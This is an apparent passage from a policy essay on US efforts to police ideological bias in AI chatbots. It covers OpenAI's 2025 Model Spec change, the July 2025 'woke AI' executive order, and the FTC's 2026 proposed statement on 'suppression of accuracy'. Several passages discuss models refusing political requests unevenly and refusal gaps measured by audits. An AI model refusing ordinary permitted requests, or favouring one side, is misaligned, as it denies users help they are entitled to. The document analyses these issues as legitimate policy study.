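In February 2025, shortly after Trump returned to office, OpenAI revised its Model Spec to prioritize "intellectual freedom". The company also said future models would avoid editorial stances and offer several perspectives on controversial subjects, as All Global News reported.

Deciding what is "controversial" takes as much judgement as deciding what is "divisive". A model could give two views on gun control but only one on transgender athletes and still follow the rule, if it classified the second question as settled. Many users would call that biased. Still, outsiders can test a promise to help both sides more easily than a promise to avoid harm, because they can ask for both sides and compare the answers.

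The Model Spec revision probably wasn't the main reason refusals fell overall. Anthropic's and Google's models, which the Model Spec doesn't cover, improved more than OpenAI's between 2024 and late 2025. Competition, public criticism and better training may all have contributed, but the available studies can't separate their effects.

Federal policy can't explain the first improvements either. The Future of Free Speech found that some models had become more open by April 2025, three months before the first federal rule on ideological bias in AI, though companies may have anticipated what the new administration wanted.

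### The order on "woke AI"

That first rule was an executive order on "woke AI", which Trump signed in July 2025. It restricts only which language models federal agencies may buy. Those models must be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", meaning accurate about facts and open about uncertainty. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

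The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies that December. It requires agencies to obtain documents from the seller, such as its acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and requires a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a maximum refusal gap or requires a particular test with opposing requests.

The word "neutral" is no more precise than "harmful". The order's example of a dogma that models must not favour is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the left, and it includes no equivalent from the right. An official guided by that example might notice left-wing slant more readily than right-wing slant.

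The disclosure requirement is clearer, because an agency can check whether a company has published its instructions to a model without deciding whether those instructions are neutral. Supporters of the order can also argue that the government, like any customer, may choose what it buys.

Critics worry that this also puts pressure on products for everyone else, since a company may not want to maintain a separate model for the government. The free-speech group FIRE argues that free expression shouldn't "rise and fall with the party in power". A later administration could keep the word "neutral" but change the example given with it.

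### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain how that law applies to AI models (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). The deadline was 90 days (Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026), but the FTC published its proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, almost four months late.

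The proposal concerns what the FTC calls the "suppression of accuracy". Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company could break the law by secretly steering its model towards an ideological goal instead of what users request or reasonably expect. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that earlier FTC action on AI mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do.

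Some harm rules could become a legal risk. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that companies might violate Section 5 of the FTC Act by training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups. The FTC (2026) criticised Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which is meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems, for appearing to force companies to advance "the state's ideological objectives". It argued that federal law overrides such state laws where they conflict.

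The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comments, which were due by 31 July 2026. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version. Even a final policy statement would only describe how the agency intends to apply existing law, and courts could disagree with its interpretation.

### Is "ideological" any clearer than "harmful"?

Suppose a company trains its model not to repeat stereotypes about immigrants. One official might consider this an ideological goal, and another an attempt to make the model more accurate. The proposal's wording allows either reading, so the official has the same freedom that a labeller has with "hateful", but can also take the company to court.

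The narrower term "undisclosed" supports the best argument for the proposal. A company that advertises an objective assistant and secretly instructs it to favour one party has misled its customers, whichever party it favours. Critics have accused xAI of making Grok ignore sources critical of Elon Musk and Trump. If the FTC applied its statement evenly, it would investigate an accusation like that as readily as a complaint about left-wing slant. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson says the agency wants to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", but he also presents the policy as a way to advance Trump's goals for American AI.

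In *Chilling Political Dissent*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, Calvert (2026) calls the FTC's premise "speculative" and its idea of consumers' reasonable expectations "amorphous". He notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. By contrast, he considers the Oversight Board's study of criticism of governments to be evidence of a real problem.

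Calvert is right that the FTC offers little evidence, though the audits of political requests and filters give some reason for concern about unequal treatment in domestic politics. They don't show that any company caused it secretly and on purpose, which is mostly what the FTC's theory is about. The Oversight Board's study has the same limitation, since the Board could not determine why models protected some governments.

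Other critics object to the FTC's role. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Noble and Tsukayama argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". They want the FTC to withdraw the proposal and concentrate on protecting consumers. Keith Fentonmiller, in Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), objects that the FTC hasn't identified any deceived consumers and ignores free-speech precedents. He compares the proposal to the FTC's 1978 plan to restrict television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes, after which Congress limited the agency's powers.

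The emphasis on hidden goals would also miss much of the unequal treatment that audits can detect. If a model refuses one side more often because its labellers interpreted "divisive" differently, the company may have no ideological goal to disclose. Even if it published every instruction it gave the labellers, the model could still have the same refusal gap.
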